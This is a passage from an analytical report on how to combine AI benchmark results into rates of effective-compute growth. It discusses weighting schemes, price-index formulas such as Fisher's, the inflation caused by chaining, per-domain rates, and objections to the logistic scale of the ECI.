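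A weighted average may be the wrong way to combine benchmarks, even if the weights are well chosen. It lets a strong domain make up for a weak one, but an AI system that writes excellent code and chooses hopeless experiments doesn't produce much research. If every part of the work is indispensable, the slowest part limits overall progress, and the relevant rate in the table's second row is closer to 4.5× than to 15×. How far researchers can work around a weak part is a factual question that can't be settled by choosing weights.

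The case for economic weights is strongest for benchmarks made of long freelance projects, but these are among the worst for converting scores into compute. Small reference models would score close to zero on them, so k would be almost impossible to measure.

### Money as the measure

Measuring improvement in money is the fullest form of purpose weighting, because customers set the weights themselves. The amount people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, in a unit everyone already uses, and nobody has to define general capability first. People have obvious reasons to care if unemployment doubles, while it is unclear why they should care if the ECI reaches 300. If AI transforms the world, the change will probably show up in economic statistics as it happens.

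Economic figures are distorted too, because competition, investor subsidies and how fast firms reorganise all affect what people spend on AI. AI companies' revenue and capital spending have grown roughly exponentially, but the effect on employment has been much harder to determine. Economic effects can also appear long after the ability that makes them possible, or all at once when a product makes that ability convenient.

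Money is a good measure of what AI is worth but a poor measure of effective compute, because a model's price depends on what else is for sale. A model that led the market in 2023 would sell for very little today, although it is just as capable as it was then. To measure k in dollars, an analyst would need to know what customers would pay for reference models of several sizes if nothing better existed, which can't be observed in any market.

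### Borrowing from price statistics

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem choosing weights, because what people buy changes over time. In 1871 Étienne Laspeyres proposed weighting prices by what people bought in the earlier period, and in 1874 Hermann Paasche proposed using the later period instead. In 1922 Irving Fisher argued for the geometric mean of the two resulting indexes.

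The same formulas work for a benchmark index. Suppose the weight of mathematics in the two-domain index of mathematics and recall rose from 20% to 80% over a period. The old weights give growth of about 8× a year, the new weights about 79×, and the geometric mean of the two rates is about 25×.

Fisher's formula removes the need to choose between the old benchmark mix and the new one. It also gives the same rate whether growth is measured forwards or backwards in time. An analyst who always uses the starting weights finds that effective compute grows by a factor of 8 a year going forwards but shrinks by a factor of 79 a year going backwards, because the starting weights are then the recent ones. With Fisher's formula, the factor is 25 in both directions.

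But the formula needs two sets of weights, and any problem with them affects the result. If mathematics had gone from 10% to 60% instead, the geometric mean would be about 14×. Price statisticians can observe their weights because people leave records of what they buy. They also have a theory that defines the true answer. For a household with constant tastes that would spend its money in the same proportions at any income, the true rise in the cost of living lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres figures. Nobody buys benchmarks in this sense, so there are no spending records to supply the weights and no true figure for the geometric mean to approximate.

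A price index has no 1990 price to compare with today's price of a smartphone, and a capability index similarly cannot compare old and new recipes on agentic tasks if the old models score zero. Statistical offices deal with changing products by updating their baskets often and chaining the results, so that each year's growth uses recent weights, but chaining can go badly wrong for an AI index.

### Apples, oranges and pears

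A hypothetical farm harvests one tonne each of apples, oranges and pears. The apple harvest grows tenfold in 2022, the orange harvest in 2023 and the pear harvest in 2024.

| Year | Apples | Oranges | Pears | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |
| 2022 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 4× |
| 2023 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1.75× |
| 2024 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | about 1.4× |

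Vladimir Nesov has argued against multiplying yearly efficiency gains together, using the example of a farm that produces ten times as much fruit as before, although multiplying its yearly gains would give a thousand times. Each year's gain is real, but it applies only to the fruit that mattered that year.

The same applies to effective compute. Suppose better recipes multiply effective compute by ten in coding one year, in mathematics the next and in tool use the year after, while physical compute stays the same. After three years, the new model matches a reference model with ten times the compute in every domain. By the matching argument from earlier, any index with a fixed mix must report 10× growth over the period. A chained index that moves its weight each year to the domain that is improving can report up to 1,000×. Linking versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into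 one series risks inflating growth in this way, because each version emphasises what the latest models are learning to do.

Improvements to training recipes can also stop helping as models grow. A data filter that helps a small model may do nothing for a larger one that needs more text, and then it shouldn't count towards the efficiency of today's frontier models.

The objection has limits, because the largest known gains have lasted. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and their lead widens as compute grows. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that Chinchilla scaling cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the size of GPT-2 and about 4 at the size of Google's PaLM. Gains like these compound. To find out how much of the total gain compounds, researchers would have to train the complete old and new recipes and compare them on one test, rather than multiply gains that different people measured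 on different tests.

### One rate for each domain

The remaining option is to publish no overall rate and instead report effective-compute growth for each domain, with its uncertainty. Readers would then supply their own weights. Chaining can't inflate these figures as long as each domain keeps the same tests.

In the invented example, the range from 4.5× for recall to 207× for mathematics is too wide to plan with, but modest agreement about the weights narrows it a lot. If everyone accepts that mathematics should make up between 20% and 60% of an index of mathematics and recall, the implied rate is between about 8× and 34×. Because the assumption is stated, anyone who rejects it can work out a different range.

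A rate for a single domain still depends on a choice of weights. Within mathematics, the same extra training was worth a 5× increase in effective compute on school word problems and a 1,700× increase on competition problems, so a single rate for mathematics depends on how much weight each kind of problem gets. Even on a single benchmark, the estimate depends on the score to be matched.

An estimate of compute savings is not arbitrary when it is limited to one test and two specific recipes. Suppose a developer can reach 70% on a particular test with a fifth of the compute that a particular older recipe needed a year earlier. Another analyst can check that result, but it applies only to that test and those two recipes. Arbitrary choices come in when someone combines such results into a rate for AI as a whole.

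### The objection to the scale itself

This report has so far treated index points as a usable measure of capability, but sceptics deny that they are. The ECI uses a logistic curve to determine how much capability a gain in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and going from 88% to 97% is a gain of about 1.5 units. The clipped straight line fits the data of Ho and colleagues about equally well, but with it the second gain is only 0.4 times as large as the first.

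If we did not assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Claims that capability is growing steadily, or that it sped up in 2024, therefore depend partly on the assumed curve. IQ scores have the same weakness, since the step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 because test designers defined the scale that way.

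Converting to effective compute avoids the objection when the reference family includes models that score above and below the new one, because matching uses only how the models rank. The estimate then depends only on the mix and on measurement error.

The objection that the rate is arbitrary applies fully to models that score above the reference family. The best model of June 2026 is about 33 ECI points above the largest LLaMA 3.1. With k at 4 points, that gap corresponds to about 3,800 times the LLaMA model's training compute. Nobody has trained a model on that scale with the LLaMA recipe, so no observation can confirm the figure. A different curve that stretched the scale by 20% above the LLaMA model's score and left it unchanged below would raise the factor to about 20,000 and the yearly growth rate from about 33× to 67×, while keeping the models in the same order.

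For agentic tasks or very hard mathematics, the efficiency gain may be undefined, because the old recipe might not reach the new model's score with any amount of compute. Distillation also creates a problem for the definition. Epoch AI's newsletter post gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Judged by the compute needed to match a score, its recipe is about 30 times as efficient. But distillation requires an existing teacher, so it doesn't let a developer surpass the teacher with the same training compute.

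Ho and colleagues also asked how much capability rises each year at a fixed amount of training compute. This measure doesn't require an old recipe to reach a new score. Across 19 levels of compute, they found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 index units a year, with a median of about 0.4. But because the gains are measured in index units, their size depends on the curve that the sceptics object to.
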